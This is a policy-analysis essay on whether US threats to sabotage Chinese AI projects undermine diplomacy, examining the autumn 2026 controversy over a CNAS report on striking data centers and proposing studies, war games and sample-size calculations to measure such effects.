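In the summer of 2026, the United States and China accused each other of breaking into vital infrastructure, and an American analyst discussed bombing Chinese data centers. Before the end of September, the two governments agreed to set up an emergency channel for AI incidents. This is the closest thing yet to a real test of whether talk of sabotage ruins diplomacy over AI, though a mild one, because neither government had publicly threatened the other's AI projects.

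### From trade war to dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI's risks in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Rivalry dominated the following year. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race," and three days later Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for AI cooperation. Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce that October, and the United States loosened its controls on chip exports in December.

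The US and Chinese leaders discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. They told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a Center for a New American Security report by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official who now works there. Stokes thought this had improved the prospects for AI diplomacy. His report also led to the controversy over bombing data centers, but it came out three months after the leaders' instruction, so it cannot have prompted Beijing to agree to talks.

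i-Media's *US Think Tank Lists Bombing China's AI Data Centers as an Option* (2026), a Taiwanese article, cites Reuters as saying that the first formal dialogue on AI safety would take place in mid-September. The agenda included cyberattacks that use AI. The talks happened during consultations on trade the weekend before Xi visited Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Stokes had said earlier that month that "constructive" was about the best anyone could hope for.

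On September 25 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both announcements, but the Chinese one refers to an "AI Dialogue." The Americans promised the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese "in November." Otherwise the two texts match closely, and both commit the governments only to exchange views on risks and benefits.

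Neither text explains what would count as an incident. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel before the summit, wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

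A channel of this kind would help if an AI system escaped its developer's control. It might help less in the situation that worries MAIM's critics, where a data center fails and its owner suspects an attack. Bessent describes a government reporting on its own models, but the owner would want to ask the other government whether it was responsible and have some reason to believe the answer.

### What happened in November?

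On November 11, Bessent said the two countries had launched the new dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The launch may not have included a session, because six days later EconoTimes still described the talks as due that month.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. On November 20 Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The announcement does not show whether the promised dialogue between officials met on schedule, because the leaders' conversation could have either replaced it or followed it.

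The Shenzhen understanding is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 pledge, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Someone who approves a list of targets once a day and someone who authorizes every shot are both "involved." Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the idea would work. Compliance would also be very hard to verify, because a foreign government cannot see whether an officer made a decision or merely accepted a machine's advice. Washington tightened a ban on Chinese companies around the same time, so the diplomacy did not replace economic pressure.

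### What Stokes proposed

In a report published on August 27, Stokes considers how the United States and China might behave if AGI were imminent or already existed, but takes no position on whether it will arrive. One of the report's nine recommendations is an exercise to work out when and how Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI. Another is to create diplomatic channels with China and put AGI on the agenda. Stokes also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

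Neither the executive summary nor the introduction mentions military strikes. According to the summary, AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, because the country that had it would still need to turn it into wealth and power. MAIM's supporters expect AGI to confer a much more decisive advantage.

Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage elsewhere in the report on how a "laggard state" might try to sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes suggests there that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Wilkins also quotes him as writing that conventional munitions could destroy data centers. On September 3 Stokes told an online audience that American defense and intelligence agencies should start working out what they would need to know before taking such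 steps.

Wilkins takes the lagging country to be the United States. But Wang (2026), in *He Lit the Fuse! Will the US Military Bomb Communist China?*, reports that Stokes later said on social media that he had been describing the options of whichever country fell behind. Wang's article has a sensational headline and appeared on a partisan Chinese-language site, but it is more careful than most on this point. Wang also says the report identifies strikes as the riskiest option and the most likely to cause escalation.

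Several Chinese outlets left out these qualifications. *"Extremely Reckless": US Think Tank Proposes Attacking Chinese Data Centers* (2026), from the nationalist news site Guancha, presented a list of options as a proposal. Kankan News's *AI Expert: Reckless Talk of Attacking Chinese Data Centers Shows America Is Rattled* (2026) did much the same. The table lists five descriptions of what Stokes wanted, from mildest to harshest.

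| Source | What Stokes wanted, according to the source |
|---|---|
| CNAS summary | An exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene |
| Wang | An assessment of what leaders would need to know before deciding whether and how to respond |
| Wilkins | Readiness drills for responses up to and including military strikes |
| Kankan News | An assessment of what intelligence the agencies would need to carry out strikes |
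| Guancha headline | An attack on Chinese data centers |

Hendrycks and Khoja expect vague red lines to become clearer through dialogue, but in this case the message became cruder as it spread. Within about a week, many Chinese readers had seen a version that left out the recommendation to talk to China. A government could avoid some of this distortion by delivering a warning privately. But in a democracy, a policy of threatening sabotage would need public debate, budgets and exercises, and journalists would report on those too.

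### How Chinese commentators replied

Guancha acknowledged that a think tank report is not a government decision, but argued that publicly discussing strikes on Chinese data centers would still "poison the atmosphere." Critics of sabotage threats make almost the same claim, but Guancha offered it as a complaint and gave no evidence of an effect on the talks. The article also restated Beijing's position that humans must keep control of military AI. Eleven weeks later, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed on something very similar. Public discussion of strikes evidently did not prevent agreement on a statement that China already favored.

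Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run newspaper Global Times, went much further. In *If the US Strikes Chinese Data Centers, We Should Hit Back at Targets on Its Soil* (2026), he argued that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war. He proposed striking American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific first, then firing missiles at the United States itself. An intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead would cost only a few hundred million yuan, he wrote, and China could easily afford it. Attacks on data centers had a precedent, since Iran had bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that March.

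Hu also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible, preferably before the Pentagon's forecast date of 2030. He invited a Chinese think tank to publish a matching set of proposals against the United States. American hardliners could then have quoted those proposals as proof of China's intentions, just as Hu quoted Stokes.

Hu noted that he had called for a larger arsenal many times before, so this is weaker evidence of a spiral than it first appears. The report gave him a new argument for that position, much as the killing of Fakhrizadeh did for Iranian lawmakers who already had a bill to expand the nuclear program. It would be stronger evidence of harm if a Chinese expert who had favored talks changed sides because of the report.

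Hu explained his demands by saying that he did not want war and thought firmness and preparation would prevent it. Like MAIM's supporters, he accepts the deterrence model, and he applies it to the United States. If American officials think the same way about China, the two sides are in the position Jervis described. Hu saw Stokes as representing an extreme circle that would do anything to preserve American dominance, and he noted that such people move in and out of government.

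The Kankan article reported a different reaction from Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, who thought the talk of attacks showed that Americans were rattled. This view could also make an agreement harder to reach. Officials who believe a rival is threatening them because it is losing its lead have a reason to wait, since they may get better terms later.

Hu wanted more missiles and warheads, which would make a strike on Chinese data centers more dangerous for the United States. He did not ask Beijing to cancel the talks, speed up AI research or hide its data centers. If Beijing followed his advice, an American threat of physical attack would become less believable, while a threat of covert disruption might be less affected. Hu was writing as a retired journalist, and he said that officials in neither country had speculated publicly in this way. His article shows which arguments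 a sabotage threat would give Chinese hardliners, but not how many people in power would accept them.

### The hackers already inside

American agencies warned in February 2024 that a Chinese group they called Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of power, water and transport operators so that it could disrupt their services in a crisis. China denied it. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had alluded to these intrusions at a meeting in December 2024. The Americans present took the remarks as an admission and as a warning over Taiwan. If they were right, China had made a tacit threat of sabotage, though not about AI.

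The dispute resumed just as Stokes's report came out. On August 26, 2026, the Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), a Global Times article, reports the American claim that a state-sponsored group called QTFY created the platforms and that Chinese hackers used them against critical infrastructure. The next day Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said the accusation lacked evidence.

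Lin then accused the United States of doing the same. China's Ministry of State Security had announced in October 2025 that the US National Security Agency had infiltrated the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. Phone networks, power grids and banks depend on accurate clocks. Lin said the agency had put itself in a position to disrupt the center, and that Washington had never responded to the charge. A Chinese security expert also told the newspaper that a group called NightEagle was targeting companies that work on large AI models, mainly to steal information.

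Feng's article comes from a state newspaper, and neither government has released enough evidence for outsiders to check all its allegations. But if the two governments' allegations are even partly true, both countries have been preparing to disrupt infrastructure that AI projects rely on. Hendrycks and Khoja regard such preparations as routine, and both governments continued with the talks. Lin himself ended by calling for dialogue with the United States on an equal footing.

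Neither government has publicly offered to leave these systems alone in return for limits on AI, and a sabotage threat needs such terms to produce a bargain. The intrusions could still affect what each side will accept. A Chinese official who believes American spies are inside the national time service would be especially wary of letting foreign engineers into a data center. The September agreement did not require such access, so it did not test whether that suspicion would lead China to refuse it.

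### How much can one autumn show?

The September talks began about two weeks after the Chinese commentary, and the agreement followed that month. This is evidence against the idea that any public mention of sabotage will wreck diplomacy. It is weaker evidence about smaller effects, because the leaders had already ordered the talks and scheduled a summit.

The September agreement is stronger evidence against serious harm from the talk of strikes than against mild harm, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that without the talk, the chance of an agreement was 90 percent. One observer thinks it equally likely that the talk did no harm or that it cut the chance to 30 percent. After seeing the agreement, this observer should lower the probability of serious harm from 50 to 25 percent. A second observer thinks it equally likely that the talk did no harm or that it cut the chance to 80 percent.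 This observer should lower the probability of mild harm only from 50 to about 47 percent.

Neither calculation applies directly to a threat from a government, which Chinese officials could not dismiss as one analyst's opinion. They would also have to decide how to respond publicly, and a planned summit might be cancelled as a result.

Supporters of MAIM can't claim the agreement as a success either. In the weeks before the summit, prominent people in technology and politics increasingly called for stricter AI regulation, according to ChinaTechNews.com. Worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks and a wish to keep the trade truce going also gave both governments reasons to talk. On September 28 China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). That suggests Beijing hoped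 to benefit from cooperation as well as protect itself from danger.

The two governments have also agreed only to measures that constrain them very little. An incident channel and a dialogue do not require companies to slow down or anyone to reveal where their chips are. The Shenzhen understanding covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit what developers build. If sabotage threats harm negotiations mainly by making states unwilling to accept inspectors, that harm would not have shown up in any of these agreements.

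Washington and Beijing have so far not agreed to limits on AI development, either with or without talk of sabotage. Their 2024 Geneva talks produced no such limits, even though there was no public controversy over bombing data centers at the time. This suggests that talk of sabotage is not the main obstacle, and it makes it harder for critics to argue that the two sides would have gone further in a better atmosphere.

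## What evidence could settle the question?

Nobody can rerun September 2026 without the talk of bombing Chinese data centers to see whether Washington and Beijing would have agreed to more than an incident channel. Any attempt to measure how a threat affects negotiations has the same problem. Researchers have to decide exactly what they want to measure, then find or create a substitute for the missing comparison.

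### What would a study measure?

Testing whether sabotage threats poison negotiations requires specifying the threat, the outcome, the alternative and the deadline. Suppose that in January 2027 the US government privately warns China that it will disrupt any project to fully automate AI research, and also offers a mutual, inspected cap on such research. The question is then whether the warning makes it less likely that a cap of this kind will have been in force for at least a year by the end of 2031, compared with making the same offer without the warning.

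The effect of a sabotage threat is the chance of negotiated limits with the threat minus the chance without it. If those chances were 14 and 10 percent, the threat would raise the chance of limits by 4 percentage points.

Changing any part of the question, such as the time period, can change the answer. Deterrence over AI may be only temporary, and *Against racing to AGI* describes eventual escalation as quite plausible if rivals never reduce their threats. A threat that looks helpful after two years might therefore look harmful after ten.

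The study should also count everything that follows the threat, including an attack. Excluding cases in which a state carried out its threat would leave out some of the worst results.

Averages can mislead too. Suppose threats raise the chance of an agreement by ten percentage points with greedy governments and lower it by ten with frightened ones. If there are equal numbers of each, the average effect is zero, even though the threat matters a good deal in every case. American officials would need to know the effect on China in particular.

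### Where the two views disagree

Both camps expect a threatened government to be angry in public, so angry speeches are poor evidence for either. The table lists observations that would better distinguish between the two views.

| What to observe after a threat | If threats help negotiations | If threats poison them | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials write in private | They discuss the cost of refusing and the terms of a deal | They conclude that the rival will attack whatever they do | Officials write what their superiors want to read |
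| Where the AI facilities are | They mostly stay put, and some admit monitors | They disperse, and laboratories stop publishing | Power supply, land prices or commercial secrecy |
| Who gains office | People who favor talks keep their posts | Security officials replace them | A purge or reshuffle with other causes |
| What the targeted state offers | It moves closer to inspections | It withdraws inspections or adds conditions | Bargaining tactics, or a trade dispute |
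| How fast the project moves | It slows as it nears the red line | It speeds up | Technical progress or chip supply |
| What happens if the threat eases | Talks lose momentum | Talks pick up | A change of leader on either side |

Some of these observations are more informative than others. MAIM's supporters expect threats to make rivals spend money on protection, so seeing facilities disperse would not surprise them much. Suppose they give dispersal a 60 percent chance and critics give it 80 percent. After seeing it, an undecided observer should be only 57 percent confident that the critics are right. If supporters gave a 10 percent chance that the targeted state would withdraw an offer of inspections, and critics gave 50 percent, seeing a withdrawal should make the same undecided observer 83 percent confident in the critics.

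These percentages are invented, but the two camps could supply real ones. If they wrote down their estimates before the next confrontation, neither could later claim to have expected whatever happened.

### Reading the archives

Process tracing reconstructs a decision step by step from documents and interviews. If a threat persuaded a government to accept inspections, minutes from before the threat should show leaders rejecting them, and later minutes should show someone citing the threat as a reason to reconsider. If the threat hurt the chances of an agreement, the records should show someone arguing for inspections before the threat, then giving up or losing the argument because of it.

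Documents can reveal motives that are not clear from dates alone. Without Yakovlev's 1987 memorandum, for example, historians might have credited American pressure for the Soviet decision to negotiate separately over missiles in Europe.

Archival evidence can take decades to become public. The public waited 25 years to read the White House report on the Able Archer scare, and China's leaders do not publish the minutes of their meetings. Even a complete archive would show only what leaders did after a threat, so historians would still have to judge what they would have done without one.

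Records of old war games may be easier to get. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) recommends them for studying events that are rare or hard to observe. Some may describe a threat against a rival's weapons program and how the players argued about it.

### Comparing similar disputes

Researchers could also pair disputes that are similar in the balance of power, the maturity of the technology and the state of relations, but differ in whether anyone made a threat. They could then compare how often disputes with and without threats led to inspected limits. Unlike experiments, this method would study real governments with real stakes. But matching can't remove selection effects caused by unrecorded factors.

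Comparable cases are also scarce. The International Crisis Behavior dataset covers 482 crises from 1918 to 2016 (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022, *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*). If one in twelve involved a dangerous technology and states of roughly equal strength, which is probably an overestimate, about 40 would remain. An even split would leave 20 with a threat and 20 without. Barnett and Scher name three precedents for sabotage, against the nuclear programs of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. Germany was already at war with the saboteurs, and the other two countries were far weaker than the United States.

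### Tracking what experts write

An event study compares what people wrote shortly before and after a sudden event. For a sabotage threat, researchers would collect articles, speeches and official statements from both countries and check whether the writers became more suspicious of the other side or less willing to accept inspections. This takes months instead of decades, and some of the writers advise their governments.

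However, people publish what is safe or useful to publish. Chinese specialists work under censorship, and American analysts may hope for a job in the next administration. Their public writing could turn hostile while negotiators carried on as before, or stay polite after the negotiators had given up.

### Experiments with officials

The survey experiment by Cebul and colleagues had no group without a threat. A better test for MAIM would separately vary whether the rival threatens sabotage, whether it offers to share AI's benefits, and whether it promises to leave the project alone or says nothing about it. Each participant would read one of the eight resulting versions of the story, assigned at random.

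Because some versions contain a promise but no threat, the experiment would compare MAIM's threats with Mazarr's pledges of restraint. Researchers should preregister the study by publicly recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting answers. Otherwise, with eight versions to compare, they would have many opportunities to find a pattern by chance.

They should also ask participants how likely the rival is to attack. *Against racing to AGI* points out that MAIM can work only if leaders believe pressing ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation. If the warning in the story did not raise participants' estimates of that risk, a finding of no effect would reveal little about threats.

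The right people to survey would be current and former officials, military officers, and managers of AI companies in both countries. Few of them have time, and Chinese officials may be unable to answer freely.

### War games that randomize the threat

In most war games a control team decides what happens after each move, so researchers cannot repeat a session exactly. Letchford and colleagues designed SIGNAL, a war game with fixed rules, to avoid this. Three players run the imaginary countries of Orange, Green and Purple, and can trade, fight, threaten one another and sign arms control agreements. Researchers change one condition at a time, such as which nuclear weapons are available, and assign groups to conditions at random. The board version takes four hours and the online version takes one, and thousands of people have played.

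A scenario in *Superintelligence Strategy* could serve as the script for an AI version of the game. In it, an American project pulls ahead of China without anyone disrupting it, and Beijing condemns it as a severe escalation even though it has produced no superweapon. In half of the games, chosen at random, one country would begin with a sabotage threat already in force. The threat has to be part of the setup because, if players could choose, those who made threats would probably be the ones whose talks were already failing.

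SIGNAL shows how easily the rules of such a game could determine its result in advance. Its final scoring is zero-sum, so two players can gain by cooperating against the third, but all three cannot benefit from the same treaty. An AI game would need scoring that lets everyone gain from avoiding an accident. SIGNAL players also made little use of cyberattacks, apparently because the damage was temporary. Sabotage of an AI project might also cause only a delay, and the rules would have to specify how much a delay was worth. MAIM's supporters and critics would disagree about that value, so the researchers should run the game with several values.

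People also behave in ways that governments would not. Some SIGNAL players ignored the goals and used nuclear weapons at random, and others tried to arrange a peaceful three-way tie, which the scoring made impossible.

A different design compares each group with itself. War on the Rocks describes a study of 394 games with 1,090 players in which researchers could see how players revised their plans after a threat, and therefore what they would have done without it. In an AI version, a team would write down whether it intended to accept inspections, then learn of the threat and decide again. This design needs fewer games, but writing down a position might make the team more reluctant to change it.

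A war game's results can also depend on who plays it. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a war game with 580 players to study how cyber weapons affect nuclear crises. In one of their scenarios, 7 of 12 teams in Argentina put nuclear forces on alert, while none of the 7 teams at Tufts University did. If researchers presented a sabotage threat only to teams in one place, they could mistake a difference between the players for an effect of the threat. Researchers should therefore assign the threat at random within each location.

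Language models could help design the AI game, though they can't replace human players. They could play a draft thousands of times to expose rules that make agreement impossible. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) already includes scenarios on arms control as well as escalation. Researchers should use several models, because *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found systematic differences between models in simulated nuclear crises.

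A finding would be more convincing if a war game and a survey using the same scenario both produced it than if only one did. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compares results from the war game SIGNAL with those from a survey experiment that used related scenarios.

### How many cases are enough?

Chance alone can produce a gap between two groups. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of mistaking such a gap for a real effect, and they want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that exists. The second figure is the study's power. When the two groups are the same size, each needs roughly

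7.85 × 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

members, where *p* is the average of the two groups' rates and *d* is the gap between them. The 7.85 comes from the two standards just described.

Detecting a rise in support for inspections from 50 to 55 percent (*p* = 0.525, *d* = 0.05) requires about 1,570 people in each group. The table works backward from other sample sizes to the smallest difference each could detect, assuming rates near 50 percent. It treats two of the war-game studies as if researchers had split their games evenly into two groups.

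| What the researchers compare | Size of each group | Smallest gap they could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Historical disputes | 20 | 44 points |
| The 115 teams in the game by Schneider and colleagues | About 57 | 26 points |
| The 394 games described by War on the Rocks | 197 | 14 points |
| Survey respondents | 1,570 | 5 points |

The second row counts teams because players who debate a decision together do not decide independently. Schneider reports in *International Crisis Stability War Game* that the 580 players formed 115 teams of three to five. Counting each player separately would make it seem that the study could detect a gap as small as 12 points, when the smallest gap it could detect is more than twice that.

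A study comparing 20 historical cases with threats to 20 without them could reliably detect an effect only if threats moved the rate of agreement from something like 28 to 72 percent. It would miss a real effect of 20 percentage points about three times in four. A finding of "no significant difference" in such a sample would therefore be very weak evidence that threats have no effect.

Testing combinations takes even more people. An experiment with eight versions and 1,600 participants could detect a seven-point effect of the threat, because half the participants would read a threat. But MAIM's supporters expect a threat to work better when paired with an offer, and the same experiment could detect that improvement only if the offer increased the threat's effect by about 14 points. Israel's parliament, where Yarhi-Milo and colleagues ran their experiment, has only 120 members.

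The most important effect may be far too small to detect in the historical record. If a threat raised the chance of an inspected agreement from 10 to 14 percent, researchers would need about 1,040 comparable disputes with a threat, and as many without one, to detect the difference. Each group would be more than twice the size of the International Crisis Behavior dataset.

### A study of August and September 2026

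The controversy over Jacob Stokes's report is a good case for trying out an event study because it began suddenly and specialists' written reactions are dated. Researchers would first list perhaps 150 Chinese and 150 American specialists who had written about AI policy in the previous year. Choosing them in advance keeps the sample from filling up with people who wrote only because they were angry. Researchers would also record whether any specialists who used to argue for talks fell silent.

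The researchers would then collect everything these people published from July to November, remove the dates and any mention of the report, and shuffle the articles. Two coders would independently record whether each article treated the other country as an aggressor, and whether it favored talks, inspections, secrecy or faster development. They could practice on the best-known responses. Hu Xijin's article would count as hostile but not as opposed to talks. Peng Jiahao's remark that Americans were rattled fits none of these categories, so the researchers might add one for confidence. They should exclude these practice responses from the results, since the responses are the reason for studying the episode.

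CNAS published the report on August 27, but Stokes discussed strikes at an online event on September 3, and Guancha had an article about them online by 7:41 the next morning. The week between helps separate reactions to the talk of strikes from reactions to the quarrel over hacking that Feng covered, which also reached China's foreign ministry on August 27. If Chinese writing became more hostile during that week, the hacking dispute is the more likely cause, whereas a change on September 4 would more likely be due to the talk of strikes.

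The next interruption came on September 9. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency were accusing Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones. That leaves September 4 to 8 as the period least affected by other events, but five days are too few to provide enough articles. To detect a fall from 40 to 30 percent in the share of articles favoring talks, the study would need about 360 articles from before the controversy and 360 from after. It should also follow a topic that talk of strikes would hardly affect, such as farm trade, to allow for a general change in mood. Adding that topic roughly doubles the number of articles needed in each period. A longer period would provide enough articles, but it would also include the hacking and copying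 disputes and preparations for the summit.

Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in March may already have worried Chinese readers. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, Iranian state media said the Bahrain center was targeted because it supported American military and intelligence work. Reactions to Stokes might have been milder without those attacks, or stronger because the idea would have been new.

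Connecting the controversy to the agreement is even harder. Because the AI dialogue was part of the trade talks, either government might have accepted something on AI in exchange for something on tariffs. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit also extended the trade truce by two months and advanced a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods.

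The two governments also agreed at the summit to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. This allows a rough comparison with AI diplomacy, which talk of bombing data centers should have affected most. Progress on both subjects fits a general improvement in relations, but two subjects at one summit cannot show whether AI diplomacy would have made more progress without talk of bombing.

Drafts of the planned U.S.-China alert system would be better evidence. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) described the system on September 21, after the controversy. If a draft from before August 27 included visits to data centers, and China removed them in September, critics would have a strong case. Neither government has released such a draft.

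Researchers already know how the summit ended, so they cannot strictly preregister this study. It would be most valuable as a rehearsal for the next time an American or Chinese official hints at sabotage. Researchers could publish the list of authors and the coding rules beforehand, then apply both unchanged to the new case.

### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Some of the most important evidence will not be available when a government has to decide whether to threaten sabotage. Nobody can observe how Beijing reacts to an official American sabotage threat until Washington makes one, and by then Washington cannot go back and try restraint. Chinese records of Beijing's decision may stay closed for decades, and it takes years to find out whether an agreement with inspections lasts.

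A government can still work out how confident it would need to be that MAIM's supporters are right before making a threat. Suppose a threat would raise the chance of an agreement by 5 percentage points if the supporters are right and reduce it by 15 if the critics are. The threat then improves the odds of an agreement only if the supporters are more than 75 percent likely to be right. An official who thinks the critics' fears are exaggerated might put the possible loss at 5 points, which lowers the threshold to 50 percent. Accounting for the risk of war would raise the threshold, while accounting for the risk that a rival builds superintelligence in the meantime would lower it.

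The same arithmetic shows whether a study is worth waiting for. A result that is three times as likely if the supporters are right as if they are wrong would raise an official's confidence in them from 60 percent to 82 percent, above the 75 percent threshold. An official who began at 20 percent would reach only 43 percent and make the same decision as before.

A government can also begin with the steps that are easiest to reverse. Because it cannot take back a threat, it could first make an offer with a pledge of restraint, watch whether the rival moves toward inspections, and add a private warning later. But the rival may cross the proposed red line while the government waits, so the case for starting with an offer is strongest while the dangerous step is still some way off and outsiders could see it coming.

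Researchers could survey Chinese and American specialists now about inspections, secrecy and each other's intentions, and repeat the questions every few months. If a threat came, the researchers would already have the earlier answers, which they could not collect afterward.
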